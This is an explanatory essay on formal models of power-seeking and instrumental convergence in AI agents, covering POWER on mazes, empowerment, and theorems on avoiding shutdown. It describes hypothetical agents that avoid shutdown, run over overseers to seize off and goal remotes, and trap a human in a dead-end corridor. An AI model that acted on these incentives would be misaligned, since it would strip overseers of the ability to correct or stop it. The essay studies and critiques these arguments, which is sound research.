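With rewards like these, the lowest possible score is 1/2, because even an agent that ignores its rewards averages that. In an environment with $n$ states, the highest possible score is $n/(n+1)$, the average of the largest of $n$ such rewards. An agent reaches it if it can move to any state in one step and stay there. Turner and colleagues also published code that calculates POWER for small deterministic environments, which is useful for checking a program that estimates POWER by sampling.

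### POWER in a maze

In 2022, Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, worked with Simon Suo to calculate POWER on grids, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. They drew each square's reward independently at random between 0 and 1, then used value iteration to find the best policy. They averaged the results over many draws to give each square a score, and plotted the scores as a heat map.

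On a three-by-three grid, the centre scored highest. Every square is within two steps of the centre, while an agent in a corner may need four steps to reach its best square.

In a maze, the pattern depended on how far ahead the agent planned. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, junctions had the highest POWER, dead ends the lowest and corridors fell in between. All junctions had about the same POWER, wherever they were in the maze. At this $\gamma$, rewards beyond the next step count for almost nothing, so a square's POWER is roughly the average of the best reward within one move. At a dead end the agent can stay or go one way, and the better of two random rewards averages 2/3. A corridor offers three choices, for an average of 3/4, and a three-way junction offers four, for an average of 4/5.

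With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the high scores were concentrated at a few squares near the centre of the maze. Harris compares two junctions that offer the same number of moves. One is at least 10 steps from the bottom right corner, whereas the other is at most 7 steps from any square. The short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at both, but the far-sighted agent had more at the central one. The same shift from local junctions to central squares appeared on an irregular grid of 220 squares.

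A simpler set of goals lets a reader check this by hand. Each goal puts a reward of 1 on one random square and 0 everywhere else, and the agent can stay on any square. A rewarded square $d$ steps away contributes $\gamma^{d-1}$, and the agent's own square contributes 1. The POWER of a square is the average of these contributions. On the three-by-three grid with $\gamma$ at 0.9, this gives 0.956 for the centre, 0.924 for the middle of a side and 0.894 for a corner. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, only adjacent squares add much, so junctions score well. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, squares rank by their average distance from all the others.

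Heat maps can make these differences look larger than they are. Harris's animation, which runs through discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99, sets its colours by the highest and lowest values within each frame, so a small gap can fill the whole colour scale. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, neighbouring squares in an ordinary maze therefore differ by at most 0.01, and squares ten steps apart by at most 0.10. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, all the squares of a reversible maze approach the same POWER. With twelve squares and independent random rewards, that value is 12/13, or 0.923.

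The pit is different because the agent can't leave it. The pit's POWER stays at 1/2 however far-sighted the agent is. In a maze where every other move is reversible, a very far-sighted agent loses little by standing in the wrong place but a great deal by falling into the pit. Survival is therefore a much better candidate for convergence than a central position, at least for goals of this kind.

Harris's remark that POWER always rises with the agent's planning horizon is true in mazes like these, where an agent can stay on any square, but not in general. For example, the POWER of the in-between state above falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as $\gamma$ rises, because the agent cannot stay next door.

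### When the higher POWER is a detour

A heat map of POWER does not always predict where agents will go. Turner and colleagues give an example in which, with $\gamma$ approaching 1, an agent can move to a state with POWER 3/4 or to one with POWER 2/3. Moving to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The following layout reproduces those numbers. Going north takes the robot to a square where it can stay forever or walk on to a crossroads. Going north-east takes it straight to the crossroads, which opens onto two rooms that the robot can't leave once it enters. Going north gives access to three resting places and going north-east to two, which is where the 3/4 and 2/3 come from. But going north is best only if the northern square is the best of the three, which happens one time in three. Otherwise one of the rooms is best, and going north delays the robot by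 a step.

Turner and colleagues describe the difference as roughly one between a mean and a median. POWER depends on how much better a state is for each goal, whereas a count of goals treats a narrow win and a wide one alike. A demonstration should report both numbers. (The theorems about which moves are optimal for "most" reward functions need conditions that rule out detours like this one.)

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power without using averages. It compares the sets of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. One action gives strictly more power than another if its set contains everything in the other's set and something more. An agent with randomly generated final goals is then more likely than not to choose that action. To apply this to a maze, a builder has to decide what counts as an outcome. If an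 outcome is just the robot's resting place, going north gives strictly more power than going north-east, yet two thirds of the robots go north-east because they also care when they arrive. If the outcome includes the time of arrival, neither set contains the other.

### Which goals to average over

POWER is defined only for a given reward distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and an extreme choice of $\mathcal{D}$ can reverse the ranking of states. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible reward function rewards being in the terminal state, that state has the maximum POWER.

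Reasonable choices of reward distribution can give the same pit very different scores. If every state has an independent random reward, the pit scores 1/2, since it is as likely as any other state to have a high reward. If a single reward of 1 is instead placed at random on one of thirteen states, the pit and twelve squares, the pit scores 1/13. The squares then score close to 1 for a far-sighted agent that can jump into the pit at any time. Neither distribution resembles the way people set tasks, since designers are more likely to put an exit at the end of a corridor than halfway along it, and they almost never put one at the bottom of a pit.

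Giving each state its own reward also makes the result depend on how finely the builder divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state in one of Turner's examples with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can roam but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, and an agent inside can stay put or move to any other state in one step. With independent random rewards, Dreamland's POWER is 100/101, higher than a ring of twelve squares could have by itself. By this reckoning, most agents would enter Dreamland, even if its states are harmless internal processes such as counting sheep.

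Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by telling them about it. If they wouldn't, because they would see that its states are all much the same, we can no longer predict that they will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state. The second answer is more plausible for most goals that people would give a machine. Anyone who accepts it has to defend the choice of reward distribution itself, because the number of states is not enough to predict what agents will do.

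The choice of states can even make convergence disappear. Suppose the state includes a log of every command the robot issues, and the builder draws an independent reward for each possible log. A robot in the pit can still add commands to the log, so it has as many futures to choose from as a robot at a junction. Every state then has the same POWER. Few people would set goals like that, but the example shows that survival is convergent for goals about the robot's position and surroundings, not for every possible goal.

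A practical test for a demonstration is to list the goals a designer might plausibly set in that maze, average over them, and then repeat the calculation with independent random rewards. If the behaviour appears in only one of these two calculations, the builder should say which.

### Measuring options without goals

An older measure leaves goals out altogether. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Empowerment is meant to capture this kind of preparedness. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its own sensors some steps later:

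$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(S;A)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's sequence of actions, $S$ is what it senses afterwards, and the mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. An agent in a pit can reach only one state, so its empowerment is zero.

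The first test used a ten-by-ten maze. Over a horizon of five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to about 46 reachable squares. Squares with high empowerment also tended to have a low average distance to the rest of the maze, despite the short horizon. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows in general when this holds, since the maze could change completely just beyond the horizon.

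A horizon that is too long also causes trouble. With 100 steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is the same everywhere and doesn't distinguish a dead end from the centre. POWER also evens out across a reversible maze as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but small differences remain at every $\gamma$ below 1.

Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense, whereas the definition of POWER doesn't include sensors. In an open grid with a box that the agent can push, empowerment is higher near the box if the agent can perceive the box's position. If it can't, empowerment is the same everywhere in the grid, even though pushing the box has the same effects.

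Turner and colleagues object that the choice of $n$ is arbitrary and that counting end states misses some kinds of control. They compare two environments in which an agent can reach the same number of states at every horizon. In one, the agent can choose an early reward and a later one independently, while in the other the early choice restricts the later one. Empowerment is equal in both, but POWER is higher where the choices are independent. They add that measuring whole paths instead of end states might fix this.

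*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses whole paths and shows that a larger problem remains. In its example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot decides which controls work. If the robot enables a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, the person's empowerment is 9 bits, but they can reach none of the goals. If it enables the controls that lead to the goals, the person's empowerment is only 3.70 bits, but they can reach any of the goals. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore enable the unrelated switches.

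They also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The average rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on the chance of attaining each goal was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The conditions were favourable, since every outcome was a possible goal and the environments contained no useless switches. Empowerment is therefore not a suitable substitute for POWER in tests of instrumental convergence. It can pick out promising squares with little computation, but the thesis is about usefulness for goals, and empowerment is calculated without reference to any goal.

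### Can an agent gain power by giving up options?

Harris's results drew three objections from a reader, all aimed at the idea that power consists in having options open.

One objection used the example of a used car sale. Buyer and seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000, and the buyer makes a binding public promise never to pay more than $5,000. The buyer now has fewer options but gets a better deal. Harris replied that the outcome depends on the context, and that a related case had turned up in mazes with two agents, where one agent valued being able to trap the other in a dead end. The objection is sound against the slogan that power is options, but weaker against the formula for POWER, which averages what the agent can achieve. If the model includes the seller's response, the promise can raise the buyer's POWER. In a maze with one agent, nothing responds to the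 agent's commitments, so removing an option can never help.

The reader also argued that, since every decision in a finite life rules something out, babies must have more power than adults. Harris agreed and suggested testing this by sending the agent to a "death" state after a fixed number of turns. Harris's own maps suggest that the claim needs qualifying, because an agent that walks from a dead end to a junction gains POWER, which depends only on future rewards and discounts later ones. With a fixed lifespan, each move would use up a turn but might also improve the agent's position, and either effect could be larger.

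Babies also can't carry out the optimal plans used to calculate their POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a lottery. Some policy has a person buying the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would follow for each goal. In their illustration, one branch of an environment leads to three final states, but reaching two of them requires choosing the one correct action from an astronomical number. The other branch leads to two final states that are easy to find. The optimal agent has more POWER on the first branch, but an agent that is still learning has more on the second.

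The last objection was that a machine built to make paperclips might be useless for anything else and still be powerful in the ordinary sense. Harris answered that such a machine would first gather POWER that would be equally useful for making thumbtacks or safety pins, then use it all up making paperclips. It would end with none, which would mean a score of 1/2 if rewards were independent and random between 0 and 1. That answer fits a versatile machine. But a machine whose body can only make paperclips would have low POWER and a high value under its own goal, and the reader is right that averaging over goals misses this.

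Harris proposed checking the two-phase story by plotting an agent's POWER at each step on the way to its goal, to see whether it rises and then falls. In a maze, the walls alone could produce that pattern, because any path from one dead end to another passes through corridors and junctions. A robot that wandered at random between the same two squares would also show a rise and a fall, so the experiment needs one for comparison.

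## What has been proved about most goals

A builder can test only a limited number of exits, and the resulting percentages depend on which exits were chosen. Turner, Smith and colleagues found a way to make claims about every reward function at once, if the environment has a certain kind of symmetry.

### Swapping the rewards

A robot stands at a fork with two one-way doors. The left door leads through a passage to one room, A. The right door leads through a passage of the same length to a choice of two rooms, B and C. The robot can't stop in a passage, and once it enters a room it stays there forever. As in the definition of POWER, every place has its own reward, which the robot collects on each step it spends there.

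We start with any reward function that makes the left door better, such as one where going left is worth 10 and the best plan through the right door is worth 7. We then swap the rewards of A and B, and swap the rewards of the two passages.

- A robot that goes right and settles in B now collects exactly what it used to collect by going left. The right door is therefore worth at least 10.
- A robot that goes left now collects what it used to collect by going right to B. No plan through the right door was worth more than 7, so the left door is worth at most 7.

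The swap turns a reward function that favours the left door into one that favours the right. This works for any reward values and any discount factor, because the right side of the fork contains a complete copy of the left.

Doing the same swap twice restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions that favour the left can't turn into the same one that favours the right. Each left-favouring function therefore has its own right-favouring partner. But some right-favouring functions have no left-favouring partner. If C has the highest reward by a wide margin, for example, the right door is best both before and after the swap.

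Turner and colleagues call the set of all the ways to reassign the same rewards to different states an *orbit*. They compare it to an electorate in which each reassignment votes for the action it makes better. Whatever rewards one starts with, the larger branch never loses the vote:

$$\#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : \text{right is better}\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : \text{left is better}\} \quad \text{for every } R.$$

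This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorems. The claim is weaker than it sounds because it allows ties. If every state has the same reward, the orbit has only one member, and both doors are equally good under it.

The argument also works for someone who doesn't know the agent's reward function and can only assign probabilities to the possible ones. Swapping then reassigns those probabilities. If the probabilities treat all states alike, as Harris's random draws did, swapping leaves them unchanged, so the right door must be at least as likely as the left to be best.

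### From the fork to the pit

The two passages had the same length because, with unequal lengths, swapping the rewards may not change which destination is best. Suppose the robot stands one step from a pit and six steps from a room. The pit gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the room gives 0.8, and everywhere else gives 0, so the pit is best. After a swap, the room gives 1 and the pit gives 0.8. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the pit is still best because its reward starts five steps sooner. On the scale used for POWER, the pit is worth 0.8 and the room 0.59.

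Turner and colleagues avoid this problem in their main theorem by considering agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless run. This is the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Delays and rewards collected on the way no longer matter, only where the agent ends up or which loop of states it repeats for ever. If the robot can stay on any square, a loop is never strictly better than staying on the best square in it, since an average can't exceed its highest entry. The comparison then comes down to resting places. The theorem says that if one set of endings contains a copy of another, then under most reward functions the agent does at least as well to finish in the larger set. (The endings in the comparison must not share states with those left out of it.)

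With one shutdown state and $n$ other resting places, all within reach and all with different rewards, one can count the permutations exactly. The $n+1$ rewards can go in $(n+1)!$ different orders. The highest reward falls on shutdown in $n!$ of them, so shutdown is best in

$$\frac{n!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

of the permutations. In the ring of twelve squares with a pit, that is 1 in 13. By Arbital's 90 per cent threshold, avoiding the pit becomes convergent once there are nine squares to rest on. A builder can also use the fraction to test a program. If thirteen different rewards are assigned at random and the planner maximises average reward, it should choose the pit in about 7.7 per cent of runs.

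The count depends on how the builder divides up the states, as POWER does in Thorstad's Dreamland example. If the robot could choose among 100 poses in the pit, each a terminal state with its own reward, one of them would be best in 100 of every 112 permutations, and the same theorem would imply that most robots jump.

### Pac-Man without the score

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but dropping its score. In their example, a ghost is just to the player's left, and moving left ends the game at once. The game then stays in a terminal state, a game-over screen showing the final position. If the player moves in another direction, it can still reach thousands of other endings. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward therefore doesn't go left, although few of those functions resemble the original score.

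An agent like this may avoid the ghost without preferring a living Pac-Man to a dead one. The screen shows the final position, so each way of dying is a separate ending. The highest reward may well be for dying later, in another corner of the maze, and an agent with that goal avoids the ghost now so that it can be caught there.

The result for shutdown follows from a corollary that applies to *any* single resting place. The robot in the ring doesn't settle in the pit in 12 of the 13 permutations, but the same is true of the starting square and every other square. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Most reward functions won't make it stop at that exact spot, but it may still cross the spot on its way elsewhere. An agent can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so an agent that ends up anywhere else must never have entered it. An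 agent that tends not to end up in shutdown therefore tends to avoid entering it at all.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues note that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expected the main conclusions to carry over, and conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

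The argument from average reward to a discount factor just below 1 is also incomplete. For any one reward function, a high enough $\gamma$ gives the same choice of ending as average reward. In the example of the pit and the room, $\gamma$ has to exceed about 0.956. If the two rewards were 1 and 0.999, it would have to exceed 0.9998. No single discount factor is high enough for every reward function. Turner and colleagues left the connection between average reward and discounting to future work.

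Irregular chance events can break the symmetry that the theorem requires. If the floor behind the right door gives way one time in a hundred, a robot that goes right can't be certain of reaching any room, while one that goes left is certain to reach A. The right side no longer contains an exact copy of the left, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, although common sense suggests that a one per cent risk shouldn't change what most robots do.

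Each permutation also counts equally, although designers don't choose among them at random. Their choices usually favour survival, but an engineer who wants a machine to switch itself off after finishing its work is looking for one of the rare reward functions that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that good ones may be hard to find.

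The theorem also doesn't establish which way the robot will walk. In the layout with a northern square and a crossroads, going north leads to more POWER, yet it is a detour for two thirds of reward functions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because both moves lead to the crossroads, so their possible endings overlap. To predict the first move, a builder needs a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of endings and one set contains a copy of the other. Such forks are common where actions can't be undone, and the simplest example is a step into a pit.

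*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* objects to another assumption, that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, each tied to a moment in time. A robot whose goal is never to cross its own path doesn't fit that description unless its state includes everywhere it has been. Thorstad argues that the theorem does not support predictions of catastrophe.

### Agents that choose badly

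The swap argument works whenever swapping the rewards also swaps the robot's choice, even if the robot chooses badly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) turned this observation into a more general theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

Their starting point is any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if one fixed swap turns every setting that favours $A$ into a setting that favours $B$. If $n$ different swaps do this, never produce the same setting twice and never produce a setting outside the permitted range, then at least $n$ settings favour $B$ for every one that favours $A$. The 2021 theorem had guaranteed only that the larger set would not lose the vote. Under the new one, the size of the majority grows with the number of copies. If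 the left door leads to two rooms and the right door to five, the right side contains two separate copies of the left, which guarantees a majority of at least two to one. (The exact count for an average-reward maximiser is five to two.)

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man game that ends when Pac-Man is caught by the ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. These three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each column below covers two of the six possible orders, and each entry is the probability that Pac-Man escapes the ghost.

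| How the agent chooses | Death worth 0 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best ending | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the worst ending | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Favours better endings, with some randomness | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Picks at random among endings worth at least 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that tries to do as badly as possible escapes the ghost in four orders out of six, as often as one that tries to do well. The agent in the last row is a *satisficer*, which accepts anything good enough. It is certain to survive in two orders and equally likely to survive or die in the other four. Satisficing of this kind therefore doesn't remove the tendency to survive, although some people hope that an AI system with modest aims would be safer than a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same majority holds for every decision rule that depends only on the expected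 utilities of the available outcomes, as long as the larger set contains the required copies.

Under all these rules, an agent chooses an ending and then brings it about, which is quite different from choosing moves at random. A robot that picks a resting place at random from the ring and its pit picks the pit one time in 13. If it wanders at random, with the pit always within reach, it will eventually fall in.

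The same theorem can predict opposite behaviour, depending on what the builder swaps. In the opening scene of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four were fatal. An agent that considers only the reward for its first move would choose a fatal move under four reward functions for every one that sends it down the ladder. If the rewards are attached to later situations instead, the agent climbs down under most reward functions, because almost all of those situations require it to be alive. Anyone who reports that "most settings" lead to survival therefore has to say what the settings control.

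### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use the rest of the game to study what happens when an agent has to learn. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are so rare that learning algorithms failed at the game for years. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps.

For a perfect planner that cares about the screen at step 1,000, the share of reward functions that favour leaving the first room depends on how many screens are possible inside and outside it. Far more are possible outside, since the player may be in a different room with different items and a different score. If there are $n$ times as many, at least $n$ reward functions favour leaving for each one that favours staying.

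For a learning agent, the paper considers a more realistic set of goals, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the items the player holds at the end. The swaps exchange the items' weights, for example by giving the sword's weight to the key. This set contains far fewer goals than one that allows an independent reward for every screen, but a designer might plausibly write them down.

Whether the agent leaves now depends on the learning algorithm. DeepMind's DQN algorithm never got out of the first room. No choice of weights could make it leave, so it was not retargetable and the theorem does not apply to it. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can reach a sword. If it learns to stay in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights makes it leave. (The swap is hardly needed here, because an agent that can finish with both a key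 and a sword scores more by leaving under any positive weights.) Go-Explore, which stores the places it has found and how to return to them, can reach many more combinations of items and is probably more retargetable still.

This part of the paper is a semi-formal argument and does not involve training agents under many different weights. The paper also has a stricter result for one very simple learner, which tries the five opening moves, estimates their rewards and then repeats the one that seems best. For that learner, the guaranteed majority is again four to one.

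Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally easier to retarget, because an algorithm that is useful for many tasks must be able to produce many outcomes. On this view, the agents of 2022 couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown, so they didn't resist it. They also list cases where the results should cause no alarm. The agent may share its designers' interests, like a robot mapmaker that they want to keep running. It may not be retargetable at all, or it may be retargetable only over its immediate actions.

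### Agents that learned their goal

In a planning program, the reward function is the goal because the programmer wrote it in. Training uses rewards to adjust an agent's behaviour, and the resulting agent may pursue something else or have no clear goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since stressed this point about the theorems. The paper claims no more than the theorems prove, and treats it as an open question whether today's most capable AI systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

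Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close part of the gap. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, model that goal as a reward function, and ask which reward functions it could be. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The set therefore includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, since an agent that ran to the end could have been pursuing either. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

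Training does not directly constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited. Swapping those rewards among themselves therefore gives another goal that fits the training equally well, so the permutation argument applies again. Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. They prove that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training, counted within each orbit, lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Here $n$ is the number of reachable states that the agent can revisit often enough.

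"Often enough" has a precise meaning. In this model the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas it can collect the reward of another state repeatedly. A state counts towards $n$ if its visits, discounted from the agent's first move, add up to more than 1. For a square $k$ steps away on which the robot can then stay, the condition is

$$\frac{\gamma^{\,k-1}}{1-\gamma} > 1.$$

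With $\gamma$ at 0.9, this includes squares up to 22 steps away. For a robot dropped into an unfamiliar ring of twelve squares, all twelve count, so at least 12 in 13 of its compatible goals favour staying on. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, only the robot's own square and the adjacent ones count.

Because the robot receives the shutdown reward only once, the assumption that no reward is negative also matters. If every reward were negative, a far-sighted robot would usually choose the single loss from shutdown over a loss on every step, just as the robot in the worked maze, which lost reward with each move, chose to fall. The 2021 theorem doesn't need this assumption because its terminal state gives the same reward at every step forever, so adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal.

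Krakovna and Kramar also explicitly assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training, and that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. The last assumption is the hardest to accept. In their CoinRun example, the agent's goal seems to be built from features such as the coin or the end of the level. Such a goal rewards new states according to what they contain, rather than giving each one an arbitrary reward. Most permutations in the set correspond to goals that no training process is likely to produce, so what is true of most of them may be a poor guide to what trained agents do.

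The theorem also requires that the agent never reached the shutdown state in training. If it did, its behaviour in training limits what reward that state can have, and the swap may produce a goal that no longer fits that behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot trained in a maze with a working off-switch, even if its designers later move it to a maze it has never seen.

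## Adding other agents to the grid

The theorems about most goals apply to a robot that is alone in the maze. Another agent can stand in a corridor or switch the robot off, and its moves depend on its own goals. A demonstration with several agents therefore has to specify each agent's goals and what it knows about the others.

### Shoes, a crystal ball and two remote controls

Stuart Armstrong's toy model of convergent goals extends the grid with the box-pushing robot, whose overseers want only one box in the hole. In the simple version, a capable robot with a limited overseer does best by running the overseer over and then pushing in the boxes one by one. That is a single goal, so Armstrong adds three more robots:

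- The reverser has exactly the opposite goal to the box-pusher.
- The loyal robot has the same goal as the overseers, a single box in the hole.
- The guardian's goal is to keep as many overseers as possible safe.

The grid now has two overseers, each with a remote control, and a robot that runs over an overseer gets that overseer's remote. Two other objects lie on the grid for anyone to pick up. Armstrong matches all four objects to the drives on Omohundro's list.

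| Object | What it does | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Winged shoes | Let the wearer move much faster | Acquiring resources, and using them efficiently if the shoes have a limited number of charges |
| Crystal ball | Lets the holder choose its move after learning everyone else's | Self-improvement and rational decision-making |
| "Off" remote | Switches robots off | Self-protection |
| "Goal" remote | Replaces one robot's goal with another's | Preserving the goal, and preventing "counterfeit utility", in which a system fakes its own score |

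Which instrumental goal a remote illustrates depends on which robots it works on. A remote that works on every robot is a weapon, so taking it counts as acquiring a resource. If a remote works only on the robot that takes it, and that robot never presses it, the only reason to take it is to stop others from pressing it. The goal remote makes it possible to change a robot's reward function, which no square in the one-robot maze could do.

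Armstrong then asks which robots have a reason to attack the overseers when no other robots are around. The box-pusher does. The reverser does only if the overseers could move boxes themselves or build a robot that could. The loyal robot does if the overseers might shut it down before it finishes, but not if they fully understand the situation. Even the guardian would run over one overseer to save the other if it expected the pair to take a serious risk, such as building a box-pusher.

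Armstrong calls these results "only mildly supportive" of convergence, because each answer depends on details of the situation. Convergence is stronger when all four robots share the grid and the overseers sometimes press a random button. The box-pusher, the reverser and the loyal robot then all have a reason to remove the overseers and take the remotes, and to use the shoes or the ball if these help. The guardian would remove only one overseer, then use the remote to switch off or change the other robots. Armstrong concludes that agents have stronger incentives to behave alike in richer, more competitive environments with more at stake.

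The essay argues for this without computing any policies, and the second version changes two things at once. The random buttons may be enough without the rivals. Suppose a robot needs $n$ more steps to finish its task, each step carries a probability $p$ that an overseer switches it off, and taking the remote costs $k$ extra steps, after which the robot is safe. Taking the remote pays when

$$\gamma^{n+k}(1-p)^k > \gamma^n(1-p)^n, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \gamma^k > (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

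With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $p$ at 1 per cent, this holds whenever $n$ is more than twice $k$, which means a lone robot with a long task already has the incentive. The inequality depends on the task only through the number of steps it needs, so the same inequality applies to pushing boxes in and to pulling them out.

Rivals give the robot another reason to take the shoes, since an opponent may soon be wearing them if it doesn't. They also make bargaining possible, which Armstrong says is hard to model. Anyone building this grid should add the random buttons and the rivals separately to find out how much each contributes.

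### Two agents in one maze

Harris and Suo quantified incentives of this kind in a maze of 31 open squares with two agents, a "human" and an "AI", that move at the same time. Each agent can be on any square, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states.

With two agents, POWER (how well an agent can do on average over many goals) needs a new definition, because each agent's best policy depends on what the other does. Two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. A maze can have several equilibria with different values, so POWER would have no single value. Harris and Suo avoid this problem by fixing the order in which the agents learn.

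1. They draw a random reward function for the human and find its best policy while the AI moves at random.
2. They freeze that policy.
3. They draw an independent reward function for the AI and find its best policy against the frozen human.
4. They calculate how much each agent can expect to collect from every joint state when both follow these policies, and average over many draws.

The order reflects a possible future in which AI systems learn so much faster than people that, to the AI, the human seems not to change.

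Harris and Suo compare two states in which the human is on the same square but the AI is in a corridor in one and at a junction in the other. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in the corridor and 0.653 when it is at the junction, where it has more moves to choose from. The AI's POWER also rises with its own number of moves, but it hardly depends on where the human is. Across all 961 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is −0.54. Harris and Suo use the term *instrumental misalignment-by-default* for this pattern, in which positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their goals are unrelated.

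The cause is easier to see with agents that look only one step ahead. Each pair of positions has its own random reward between 0 and 1, so the human's reward depends on where the AI goes. Suppose the human has two moves. If the AI has only one, the human picks the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. If the AI has two, the human can't tell which one the AI will make and has to choose between two averages of two numbers each. Averages vary less than single numbers, so the expected value of the better one is only 37/60, or about 0.617. The AI knows the human's frozen policy, so with two moves it averages 2/3 wherever the human is.

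The AI in this example doesn't need to act against the human. Its rewards are unrelated to the human's, so for the human, an AI that pursues its own goal is no worse on average than one that wanders at random. The effect can also be large. In a maze where a fifth of the squares are dead ends, a quarter are three-way junctions and the rest are corridors, the one-step calculation gives a correlation of about −0.53 if staying put counts as a move. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the next step carries nine tenths of the weight in POWER, so unpredictability probably explains most of the −0.54 that Harris and Suo found.

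### When the agents can't share a square

Up to this point the agents could pass through each other. Harris and Suo then forbade them to occupy the same square, which left 31 × 30 = 930 joint states, and recalculated the correlations.

| Discount factor | Agents may share a square | Agents may not share a square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule weakens the negative correlation for short-sighted agents and strengthens it for far-sighted ones. The two figures of −0.45 have different causes.

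Short-sighted agents affect each other mainly by getting in the way when they are adjacent. When the AI is in the corridor, it is next to the human and the human can't move left, so the human's POWER drops from 0.680 to 0.640. When the AI is at the junction, the human's POWER barely changes, from 0.653 to 0.651. The AI's POWER is also lower next to the human. Because adjacency lowers both agents' POWER in the same states, it makes the correlation less negative.

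Far-sighted agents can exploit the rule. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an AI standing at the entrance can keep the human inside. When the human is in the corridor and the AI is close enough to block it, the human's POWER is low and the AI's is at its highest. In the example that Harris and Suo enlarge, the AI is still two steps from the blocking position, so its high POWER reflects the *option* to trap the human and doesn't show that the AI would do so under most reward functions.

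Harris and Suo report that signs of this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above $\gamma = 0.9$, though they don't publish the data. We should expect some dependence on $\gamma$, because the AI spends steps getting into position and gains only later. For a given pair of goals, blocking can become worthwhile at a sharp threshold. But POWER averages over many goals with different thresholds, so it should change smoothly, though perhaps steeply. Harris and Suo were looking at heat maps, where a small advantage could go unnoticed until it stood out from the differences around it.

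### What the design builds in

The AI's advantage comes from the training order. The human learns its policy while the AI only wanders, and that policy then stays fixed. The AI learns afterwards, with a separate policy tailored to each of the human's. A human who could adapt might stay out of the dead-end corridor, or leave it as the AI approached. Harris and Suo intended this imbalance, and they accept that their model suits the extreme case better than periods when people and AI systems learn at comparable speeds.

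Their earlier work on a three-by-three grid shows how strong the imbalance is. When both agents had identical rewards, the human's POWER was 0.914 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, but 0.921 when they swapped places. The human gained more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own because only the AI had a policy adapted to the other agent. The AI's random behaviour in the first step also matters, because replacing it with a fixed routine in early tests tended to make the human easier to exploit.

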